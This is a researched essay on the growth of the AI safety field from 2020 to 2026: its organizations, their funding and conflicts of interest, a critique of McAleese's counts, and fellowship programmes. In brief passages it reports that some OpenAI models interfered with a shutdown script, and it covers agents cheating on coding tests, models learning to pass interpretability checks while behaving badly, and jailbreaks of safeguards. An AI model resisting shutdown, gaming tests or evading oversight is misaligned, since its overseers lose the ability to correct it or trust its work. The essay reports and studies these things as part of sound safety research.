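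Apollo has grown faster than METR since 2025. It had an estimated 19 people that year. In 2026 it had about 35 in London, according to its job advertisement *Expression Of Interest*. It also opened a San Francisco office, which had three people in May, and aimed to have at least 10 there by the end of the year. Investors' money probably helped, but Apollo also started from a smaller base.

Apollo still does research inside AI companies. In November 2026 it described a four-month pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators would look at how the company trains, tests and internally uses its models, and publish reports on their findings.

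### Transluce and the smaller nonprofits

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024. The nonprofit builds tools for inspecting AI systems and shares them openly. One tool writes plain descriptions of what individual parts of a model respond to. Another, Docent, searches the long records that AI agents produce as they work.

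Docent lets researchers search every record of an agent's work for signs of cheating and read only the suspicious parts. An agent that takes a coding test might produce hundreds of pages of commands and notes, and a researcher who looks only at the final score could miss that it cheated.

Transluce is funded by donations. By September 2025, less than a year after its launch, it had about 15 people, roughly half as many as METR.

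Timaeus, founded in 2023, studies how structure forms inside a model during training. If researchers could recognize when a model learns a dangerous behavior, its developers could stop and correct it before training finished, but this is still a hope. The organization had only about eight people in 2025.

Palisade Research, which has about six people, looks for dangerous AI behaviour that it can show to officials and the public. In 2025 it reported that some OpenAI models had interfered with a script meant to shut them down. People can understand an experiment like that without knowing how a neural network works, but critics can reasonably ask how much the result depended on the exact instructions the models received.

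Many of the other new groups are tiny. Simplex and Decode Research had about two people each in 2025. Simplex uses mathematics to predict how a model will represent the world, while Decode runs a website where researchers look up and share findings about how models work internally. Aether, Contramont Research, CaML, Cadenza Labs and the Meaning Alignment Institute had three people each, ACS and Tilde had five each, and Orthogonal had one.

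The usual size of grants explains some of this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's median AI safety grant is $100,000, which pays for about one researcher for a year. That lets someone test an unusual idea without first persuading a large organization to take it up. But a two-person nonprofit also has to do its own accounting and fundraising, and it loses half its staff if one person leaves.

Some of these organizations can share an office at the London Initiative for Safe AI, which provides workspace and programmes for researchers in the city. It had a team of about 10 in 2025.

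### Goodfire and the other companies

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024 as a public benefit corporation. Ho is the chief executive. Balsam, the chief technology officer, was the first engineer at the recruiting company RippleMatch. McGrath had started Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks.

Goodfire wants to let developers look inside a model to change its behaviour, instead of the usual approach of giving it more training examples and checking whether its answers improve. Its software finds patterns of activity in the model that accompany a particular idea or habit, such as making up a fact. Developers can then watch for that pattern or train the model to produce less of it.

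Goodfire reports that it halved the rate of made-up facts in one language model this way. Together with the company Prima Mente, it also studied a model trained on biological data and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. These are the company's own claims, but they show what it hopes to sell, much of which would interest buyers who have never thought about catastrophic risk.

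Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024 and another $50 million less than a year after its founding. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the second round. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That round was about twice what METR raised in the six months to August.

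Goodfire had 29 people according to the 2025 analysis, almost as many as METR, which was founded a year earlier. Goodfire was still a public benefit corporation when it raised $150 million, according to a press release on Venture Capital Access Online.

The other new companies mostly sell security. Gray Swan AI, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, runs competitions in which people try to get past AI models' safeguards, and sells protection against such attacks. Virtue AI also tests and protects models for businesses. Realm Labs, which was founded in 2023 and had about six people in 2025, does similar work. Guide Labs instead builds models whose answers people can trace to causes they understand.

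### Why a technical group can be a company

These companies sell tools for understanding and monitoring AI systems. A hospital that uses an AI model to read scans wants to know what the model bases its answers on, and a software firm wants a warning before a coding agent deletes its database. Both will pay for a tool that helps, and their competitors can't get it without paying. Investors buy shares in these companies because they can expect sales to grow.

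An advocacy group has no customers of this kind. If ControlAI persuades Parliament to pass a law, the law applies to everyone in Britain, whether or not they gave ControlAI money. Companies pay lobbying firms, and so does Americans for Responsible Innovation, but a lobbying firm argues for what its client wants. An advocacy group that let paying clients choose its positions would soon lose its credibility with legislators.

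Some technical groups don't have customers. Businesses are unlikely to buy Timaeus's theories or Palisade's warnings. METR could probably charge AI companies for its tests, but it has decided not to because people need to trust the results.

Companies can also raise money faster than nonprofits. Luthien, which works on AI control for coding agents, was a nonprofit until 2026, when it joined Seldon Lab, a startup programme that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien (2026) explained that grants were arriving more slowly than its market was changing. It was also still waiting for the US tax authority to confirm that donations to it were tax-deductible.

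### Whether investors change the research

Some people in AI safety worry that an organization with investors will gradually drift away from safety. The best-known version of this worry is about OpenAI. In 2025, signatories of an open letter objected to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, arguing that the change would remove protections meant to keep profit from overriding its charitable purpose (AI Safety Newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*). Directors of such a corporation must balance profit and purpose, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each.

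A safety startup will find it easier to sell a tool that stops coding agents from breaking things than a study of why future models might scheme. It could end up building only such tools without anyone deciding to give up the research.

Apollo has a more specific conflict of interest. It wants to sell its monitoring tool, Watcher, first to leading companies that build or use AI agents, and it also tests some of those companies' models. The hope of a contract gives it a reason to be gentle in its reports. Apollo's warnings also now help it sell Watcher. In October 2026, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told US senators that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting less reliable, which may well be true.

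Apollo's founders have tried to guard against this with "mission seats" on the board. The directors who hold them are independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Apollo also says donors will keep funding its governance work and some of its research, and that it chooses products that should still be useful for much more capable AI systems.

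These measures offer some protection, but the other directors can always outvote the mission directors, who will hold one of three board seats, or two of six if the board grows. But Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticize that company, so he seems unlikely to quietly accept something he thinks is dangerous.

The worry about Goodfire is that training models with interpretability tools could make the tools unreliable for checking those models. Interpretability is useful partly because it offers a separate check on a model whose answers might be dishonest. A model trained with the same tool may learn to pass the tool's checks while continuing to behave badly. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* reports that the company's move into training set off a debate about this among safety researchers.

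Goodfire replies that developers need to understand a model's internals to correct it precisely, and that its customers, like everyone else, want reliable models. This argument is fairly convincing for made-up facts, since anyone can check the model's answers against the truth, but much less so for deception, which may be detectable only by looking inside the model.

Nonprofits can have conflicts of interest too. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. He added that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke its access at any time.

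The next month Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also gave up the right to block what they publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic may still ask them to leave out a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR can tell readers when it does and whether METR agrees. These terms are a good answer to the fear that METR would have to keep quiet, though they don't give METR any power to make Anthropic change what it does.

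### The UK institute as an employer

The British government was the largest new employer of technical safety staff in these years. In 2023 it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By September 2025 the institute had about 50 people in technical work, as many as METR and Apollo combined, and about 25 more in governance.

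Much of the institute's work is similar to theirs. In April 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Its experts found a general way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

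The institute therefore competes with the nonprofits for people who can build hard tests for AI agents and care about what the results mean. This probably affected Apollo most, since it was growing in London at the same time. A government job also offers steadier funding than a nonprofit that depends on grants. Nobody seems to have counted how many people chose the institute over a nonprofit, so the size of the effect is unclear.

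The institute also helped the nonprofits. METR lists the institute as a funder and partner, so some public money went to an organization that competes with the institute for staff. Researchers who wanted to test AI models also had more places to work, which may have drawn more people into the field.

AI companies have probably been the tougher competition for staff. Barnes cited their pay when explaining why METR had trouble hiring. By June 2026 the companies were also recruiting academics who might otherwise have criticized them from outside, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. By the newsletter's figures, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of some American professors.

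The newsletter suggested that access may tempt such people even more than money, because the most advanced models are inside the companies. Unlike most other nonprofits, METR can now offer some of that access, so a researcher who joins it may get to study Anthropic's unreleased models without working for Anthropic.

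## How many were founded each year, 2020 to 2025

The number of AI policy organizations founded each year roughly doubled after ChatGPT's release. The number of technical AI safety organizations founded each year either rose almost as fast or barely changed, depending on whether university research groups are counted.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one list, which Stephen McAleese published in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* in September 2025 on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He had made a smaller count in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022).

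### How McAleese made the list

McAleese searched for organizations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited each organization's website. For staff numbers he also used LinkedIn and published work, and he told a reader that each final figure was "an intuitive guess." He included organizations that focus on or contribute a lot to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

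That rule leaves out many policy organizations, including the technology industry's trade associations and opponents of regulation like the Abundance Institute. So the policy count covers groups that worry about advanced AI, plus a few older ones like the AI Now Institute, and doesn't measure how fast their opponents were organizing.

The list is very inclusive within the field. The technical table includes independent nonprofits, professors' research groups, safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes and two individual researchers. Each counts as one entry, so Stephen Byrnes, who works alone, adds as much to the 2021 count as Redwood Research does.

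A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the post counted only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. He wrote that many academics do the same work without the label, and that the post left out several Chinese groups that do use it. McAleese agreed with the first point and asked for the names of any organizations he had missed.

The totals in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also don't quite match its tables. The text gives 70 technical organizations, but the table has 69. An earlier version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people, until a reader noticed and McAleese replaced the two rows with one for 30 people. For policy, the revised text gives 49 organizations and 500 people, while the table still has 45 and 489. These gaps are too small to affect the comparison between technical and policy organizations, but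 they leave four policy organizations without a founding year that anyone can check.

### The count by year

The numbers below are calculated from McAleese's tables, which give a founding year for every entry. He published charts of how many organizations existed each year, but not how many were founded. The "all entries" columns include everything he listed. The "independent" columns leave out government bodies, teams inside AI developers, university groups, individuals and one older organization that changed its purpose.

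| Year | Technical, all entries | Non-technical, all entries | Technical, independent | Policy, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **2020–22** | 26 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| **2023–25** | 30 | 20 | 25 | 16 |

Judging by all entries, ChatGPT seems to have led to a sharp increase in new policy organizations but had little effect on technical ones. Non-technical foundings rose from 8 to 20, while technical foundings rose from 26 to 30. Technical foundings had jumped before ChatGPT, and policy foundings made a similar jump about two years later.

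The small increase in technical foundings depends on the dates of two entries. The table dates both METR and the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague to 2023. But METR's team had been working since 2022, and *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* had already listed ACS with two researchers. If both were dated to 2022, each period would have 28 technical foundings.

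The increase in policy organizations is much more robust, because six of the 20 later entries would have to move into the earlier period to make the two periods' counts equal.

### Taking out the entries that are not independent organizations

Four of the 20 non-technical entries from 2023 to 2025 are not new independent organizations. Three are government bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office. The fourth is MIRI, which appears under 2024 because it turned to policy that year. Removing these four leaves 16. None of the eight entries from 2020 to 2022 needs to be removed, so policy foundings still doubled.

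On the technical side, the earlier period loses 12 of its 26 entries: ten university groups, Stephen Byrnes, and the AI developer Anthropic. The later period loses only five: the UK institute again, the British research funding agency ARIA, a safety team at Meta, and two university groups, one of which is ACS. That leaves 14 technical foundings before ChatGPT and 25 after it, an increase of almost 80%.

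The full count of technical organizations looks flat mostly because it includes ten university groups founded from 2020 to 2022 and only two founded since. Professors may have started fewer groups, but more likely McAleese hadn't found the recent ones yet. These groups can be harder to find because a professor may simply begin supervising students on a safety topic, without the website and announcement that a new nonprofit usually has.

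His two lists support this explanation. Nine of the entries dated 2022 in the newer list were not under that year in the older one, and six of them are university groups. The older list had one of these, Sam Bowman's group at New York University, under 2020. The same thing will probably happen to groups that professors have started since 2022, so a comparison that leaves out universities is fairer.

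Excluding startups makes little difference to the result. Three of the 14 technical organizations founded before ChatGPT are companies (Lakera, Conjecture and Aligned AI), as are six of the 25 founded after it (Goodfire, Gray Swan AI, Virtue AI, Guide Labs, Realm Labs and Softmax). Without them, there are 11 technical nonprofits from before ChatGPT and 19 from after it, an increase of eight, the same as for policy organizations. The 19 could be off by one or two because the legal form of a few tiny groups is unclear.

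The list stops in September 2025, so that year's count is incomplete. We can avoid this problem by comparing 2021 and 2022 with 2023 and 2024. Between those two periods, independent technical foundings rose from 13 to 21 and policy foundings rose from 6 to 14. Both again increased by eight, but the proportional increase was much larger for policy because it started from a lower number.

The Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI, both founded in 2022, are in both tables. Counting them only as technical organizations would cut the earlier policy count from eight to six, and counting them only as policy organizations would cut the earlier technical count from 14 to 12. Either change would make the increase after ChatGPT look bigger. Two of the later policy entries, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association, are Chinese and may be closer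 to the state than a Western think tank is. Excluding them would cut the later policy count from 16 to 14.

The two tables contain 84 entries dated 2020 to 2025. Removing MIRI and the duplicate entries for three bodies leaves 80.

### What the tables miss

The policy table is missing Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Center for AI Policy, the last perhaps because it has closed. Unlike the technical table, the policy table has no column for the year an organization closed, so it could easily be missing other policy groups that have closed.

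Adding these three would raise the number of policy organizations founded after ChatGPT to 19, and the number founded in 2023 from five to eight. But people who study AI policy know these names because they have looked closely at Washington, and nobody has searched as hard for missing technical groups. Filling only the policy side's gaps would make that side seem to have grown faster even if it didn't. Adding only organizations founded from 2023 onwards causes a similar problem, because it makes the earlier period look emptier than it was.

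The technical table also has gaps. McAleese's older list included Encultured AI, founded in 2022, but the newer one doesn't. The table includes Lakera, which protects companies' AI systems from attack, but not Protect AI or HiddenLayer, two companies in the same business that were founded in 2022. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader named and would work on including them.

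The counts for recent years are probably the least complete. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese dated three technical organizations to 2021 and six to 2022. Three years later, he counted nine for 2021 and 14 for 2022. Few of the additions can be organizations founded after the earlier post, because it came out late in 2022.

The two tables have 26 entries for 2024 but only seven for 2025. When a reader asked whether the flattening of McAleese's charts in 2025 meant that the field's growth was levelling off, McAleese answered that it was only September. That explains some of the drop, but nine months at the 2024 pace would have produced about 19 entries. Either foundings slowed down, or McAleese had not yet found most of the new organizations. His experience with 2021 and 2022 makes late discovery a good explanation, though it doesn't rule out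 a slowdown.

A LessWrong commenter suspected a large undercount for a related reason. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the older post had shown fewer than 50 for that year. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese kept finding people he had previously missed, he was probably missing many current researchers too, and the true number might be 50% to 100% higher.

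McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed how he estimated staff in past years. The new method raises the old figures even if he found no new staff, so the commenter's range probably overestimates the number of missing staff. The new method can't explain the revised founding counts, because those don't depend on staff.

### Staff numbers, 2022 and 2025

McAleese estimates that the field grew from about 400 FTEs in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, with technical staff rising from about 300 to 600 and non-technical staff from about 100 to 500. But his 2022 tables add up to 277 technical staff (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical staff (range 41 to 203).

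The 2022 and 2025 counts don't cover the same organizations, so part of the growth in staff comes from the longer 2025 list. The next table splits the 2025 staff by whether their organization was in the 2022 count.

| Where people worked in 2025 | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations counted in both years | 218 (165 in 2022) | 166 (76 in 2022) |
| Organizations that existed by 2022 but were not in that year's table | 143 | 128 |
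| Entries dated 2023 to 2025 | 243 | 195 |
| **Total** | 604 | 489 |

The 128 non-technical staff in the middle row worked at 13 organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. All 13 existed in 2022, but McAleese's policy table for that year omitted them. If they had been as large then as in 2025, the 2022 total would have been 214 instead of 86, and non-technical staff would have grown a little over twofold. They were probably somewhat smaller in 2022, so the real growth was likely more than twofold but well below fivefold.

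Even for organizations in both counts, McAleese did not always estimate staff the same way. In 2022, he cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 to 4 after a reader objected that hardly anyone there worked on AI safety. In 2025, he put it at 25, although a guess by the Centre's own researcher would make it about six. That increase accounts for 21 of the 90 people that the older policy organizations appear to have gained.

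The technical totals for 2022 and 2025 cover different groups, so comparing them could understate or overstate growth. The 2022 total included 80 people in a row called "Other," mostly independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes such as MATS. The 2025 table has no such row, and without those 80, technical staff tripled from 197 to 604. But the 2025 table also includes 143 people at organizations that existed by 2022 and were missing from that year's technical table. Some of the 80 may well be among them, since MATS, for example, now has its own row. A doubling is therefore only a reasonable guess.

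Combined safety staff at the 16 technical organizations in both counts grew by only about a third. Anthropic's safety staff grew from 15 to 40 and Apart Research's from 4 to 30, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI's fell from 25 to 10. The researcher there who criticized the list said the center actually had about 18. A LessWrong commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 in the table.

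Organizations founded in 2023 or later had 40% of the technical staff and 40% of the non-technical staff in 2025. However, 85 of the 195 non-technical staff at these organizations worked for governments. Independent policy organizations founded since 2023 had about 105 people, and independent technical organizations had about 180.

McAleese also counted researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profile "AI governance," a measure that doesn't depend on his list of organizations. He found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 by 2025. Anyone can add the tag, and the subject had become fashionable, so the number of people doing the work probably rose by less than that.

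### The yearly growth rates

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also gives yearly growth rates. McAleese fitted an exponential curve, which assumes a fixed percentage of growth each year, to the technical data and got 24% a year for organizations and 21% for staff. He fitted a straight line to the non-technical data and reported growth of about 30% a year for both organizations and staff.

Linear growth adds the same number of organizations every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises and can't stay at 30%. A field that gains three organizations a year grows by 30% when it has ten and by less than 7% when it has 45.

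The 30% is probably the average annual growth rate between the first year and the last. Going from one organization to 49 in 15 years takes growth of about 30% a year, as does going from 10 people to 500. The starting point would be DeepMind's policy team, which has 10 people and is the only non-technical entry dated 2010. But it is dated 2010 because DeepMind was founded that year, and a new AI startup is very unlikely to have employed ten people on policy.

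Based on the founding dates in the table, the number of non-technical entries grew by 12% in 2020 and by 34% in 2024. Because growth sped up, these two rates describe it better than any single rate.

The staff charts are even less reliable for past years. McAleese assumed that each organization had always been its 2025 size, so he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010 onwards. A LessWrong commenter recalled at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, against about 50 in the chart, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His 2022 post instead assumed that organizations grew steadily from zero, which is more realistic for most of them.

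The staff charts in effect show when today's large organizations were founded. They don't show whether existing organizations hired more people after ChatGPT's release. The only evidence on that comes from comparing the 2022 and 2025 tables.

McAleese's 2022 forecasts were too low. His older model predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, but he counted 604. He also expected technical organizations to double from 20 to 40 by 2029, but by 2025 he counted 67 active ones. Much of the error in that forecast came from undercounting the organizations that already existed, since the newer table has 39 entries dated 2022 or earlier, about twice as many as he knew of at the time.

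Policy foundings sped up much more than technical ones after ChatGPT, but both groups grew by about the same percentage from their size at the end of 2022. The non-technical table had 25 entries from before 2023 and gained 20 more, an increase of 80%. The technical table had 39 and gained 30, an increase of 77%, ignoring closures.

### Later counts

A history of the field posted on LessWrong in July 2026 seems at first to confirm these numbers. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including a record 24 new organizations in 2024 and seven in 2025.

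The paper took its new organizations from McAleese's field growth analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to its appendix, so it is not independent evidence. The numbers are consistent with this. McAleese's tables have seven entries for 2025, five technical and two non-technical, and 26 for 2024, or 25 without MIRI. The names in the two datasets are also largely the same.

The later dataset has 31 foundings from 2024 to June 2026. Of these, 24 were in 2024 and seven in 2025, which leaves none for the first half of 2026. That is hard to believe, since the field had just added dozens of organizations, but it is what one would expect if the names came from a list that stopped in September 2025. The fall from 24 to seven therefore reflects McAleese's incomplete data for 2025, and is no better evidence of a slowdown than McAleese's own count.

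*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a more thorough count, a project for MATS that tried in spring 2026 to find every organization working on AI safety, with its headcount and yearly spending, almost entirely from public information. The notes don't include the results, which their author expected MATS to publish in a formal report later that year. That report should give much better staff numbers than McAleese's guesses, but it will help with the founding rate only if it also gives the year each organization opened. It will also miss any organizations founded after the spring, when the author expected a large amount of new funding.

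## Policy fellowships and technical training programmes

Many of the new organizations' staff, and some of their founders, came through a fellowship or training programme. Policy fellowships mostly teach people with technical knowledge how government works. Technical programmes mostly pair newcomers with an experienced researcher for a few months.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, runs a fellowship that places experts in AI and biotechnology in government offices and think tanks. Its director and co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, previously recruited staff for CSET. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that technical people were risky to hire because they lacked policy experience, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He started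 the fellowship to give technical people a way into policy work. Its first class was in 2022.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for the cohort that starts work in 2027. The application deadline was 30 August 2026. Selection involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

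From January to March the new fellows train part-time and online, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and then meet for a weekend in Washington. In April and May they choose which offices to approach, while Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers and start in the summer.

During the placement, Horizon pays the fellow and the host directs the work, so a senator's office gets an AI expert for free. Ordinary fellows stay for a year and can sometimes renew for a second. Junior fellows stay for six months and can only go to think tanks. Past hosts include the State Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

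Horizon's ordinary fellows in the 2027 cohort will earn $130,000 a year before benefits, up from $105,000 in 2023. Horizon has added a senior level, for people with about 12 or more years' experience, that pays at least $190,000. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he didn't want pay so high that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Attracting such people gets harder to avoid as the pay rises, though AI companies pay far more.

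By 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was training and placing another 35, its largest cohort, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists a $113,000 salary for that cohort, so a year's base pay for 35 ordinary fellows would cost about $4 million. Horizon's total spending in its first year as an independent nonprofit was $2.66 million.

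Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* earlier put the share who stayed in such work at 100%. Both figures are high, but Horizon picks people who want this kind of career. The figures include jobs at think tanks, so they don't show how many fellows stayed in government.

Horizon has also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Applications closed on 22 July 2026.

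### The controversy over fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay for staff in this way. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest, let alone draft laws about them. He described the arrangement as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress.

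That was an exaggeration, because the money came from Open Philanthropy and not from an AI company. But Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy staff member sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said any profit from the investment would go to his philanthropic work.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. This was the critics' most practical proposal, because Horizon already named fellows and their placements on its website. An office could have told visitors who was paying its AI adviser without revealing anything confidential.

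Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. The next month he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Several of the offices said their own senior staff supervised the fellows. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI.

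Horizon's claim about screening is the weakest part of its answer. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Politico found that this language was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Early applicants could reasonably have thought that their views on risk mattered, and fellows who already shared a donor's concerns could act on them without being told to.

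Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This is good evidence that Horizon wasn't helping one party, but critics mainly objected to the attention both parties were giving catastrophic risk.

Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, but tax filings now give a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million (39%) from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. The couple's real share could be higher, because the next two funders listed, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on other donors' money.

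### Other policy programmes

Like Horizon, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science pay for technology experts to work in Congress, as both Horizon and Open Philanthropy noted in 2023. In Brussels, Talos trains people for careers in European policy and helps place them.

Some shorter fellowships don't place anyone in government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs one in Washington. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes it as a three-month bipartisan programme in which participants do a research project under expert guidance. The fellowship paid $21,000, according to the AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* announces the next round and says GovAI was founded at Yale in 2016, two years earlier than the date in McAleese's table.

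The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a similar fellowship. Its 2026 fellows could work remotely but had to spend the first two weeks in Washington. Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026) lists the pay as $15,000 for the three months, or $22,000 for senior fellows. People also move into policy fellowships from technical programmes. One fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* had recently finished MATS, the largest of those programmes.

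Other courses are for people who already work in policy. In autumn 2026 GovAI ran a part-time, 12-week course for government and think tank staff. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank that has also hosted Horizon fellows, teaches over weekly lunches and dinners. According to its fellowship page, topics in 2026 included energy supply, chip exports to China and the effects of AI on children. The foundation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, which took applications until 30 October 2026, requires no technical background. Each fellow writes a policy memo or does a project with a mentor.

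The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, teaches congressional staff directly through a six-week AI course, which it ran for the second time in 2026. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* promises a "market-oriented lens" and includes the institute's own research. R Street doesn't place its own people in congressional offices, so it has less day-to-day influence there than a funder of fellows could have. It is also open about its opinions, so staff know them when they sign up.

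### MATS and the technical programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) calls itself the largest AI safety research fellowship. Its autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and provides housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing. Most fellows do technical research, but some work on policy.

About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. A language model screened out the weakest applications, then helped score the rest. For experimental research, MATS weighted research skills at 50%, technical ability at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the mentors' work. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to individual mentors.

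Under this formula, an applicant with perfect marks but a background in a distant field would score 80%. This fits poorly with the promise in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* to look for talent that traditional routes might overlook. With this many applicants, losing a fifth of the score could easily keep an applicant from reaching the mentors.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Ryan Kidd of MATS in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*. Another commenter thought the typical participant had nonetheless got worse, and that half of participants couldn't explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved.

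Both could be right, since someone can be a better programmer than earlier fellows and still know less about why the field exists. One person who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought the quality of participants had gone down slightly, but remembered more very weak ones in 2023.

Among the other technical programmes, ARENA teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires. Participants at LASR Labs in London work on a paper in small teams. SPAR lets people do research part-time and remotely with a mentor. The AI company Anthropic runs Anthropic Fellows, so participants learn from a possible employer. According to Kidd, former MATS staff helped relaunch the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

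| Programme | First cohort | Latest cohort size | Applications | Pay | Where alumni went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2022 | 35 (2026) | — | $130,000 a year (2027) | Over 90% in policy or government |
| GovAI, Washington | — | — | — | $21,000 for three months (2026) | — |
| IAPS | — | — | — | $15,000 or $22,000 for three months (2026) | — |
| MATS | 2022, for open applications | About 120 (summer 2026) | About 2,200, with offers to about 5% | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals (autumn 2026) | 80% of those who finished before 2025 in AI safety or security |

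A dash means no figure was found. The table omits TechCongress, Talos, the Foundation for American Innovation, Astra, LASR Labs, ARENA, SPAR and Anthropic Fellows because no comparable figures were found for them.

Many MATS alumni in that 80% work at AI companies. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some safety researchers worry about where such careers lead. One commenter on Kidd's post, who had helped recruit for MIRI-linked workshops between 2018 and 2020, wrote that the participant whose mind they had most obviously changed took a job a few months later at OpenAI making its models more capable.

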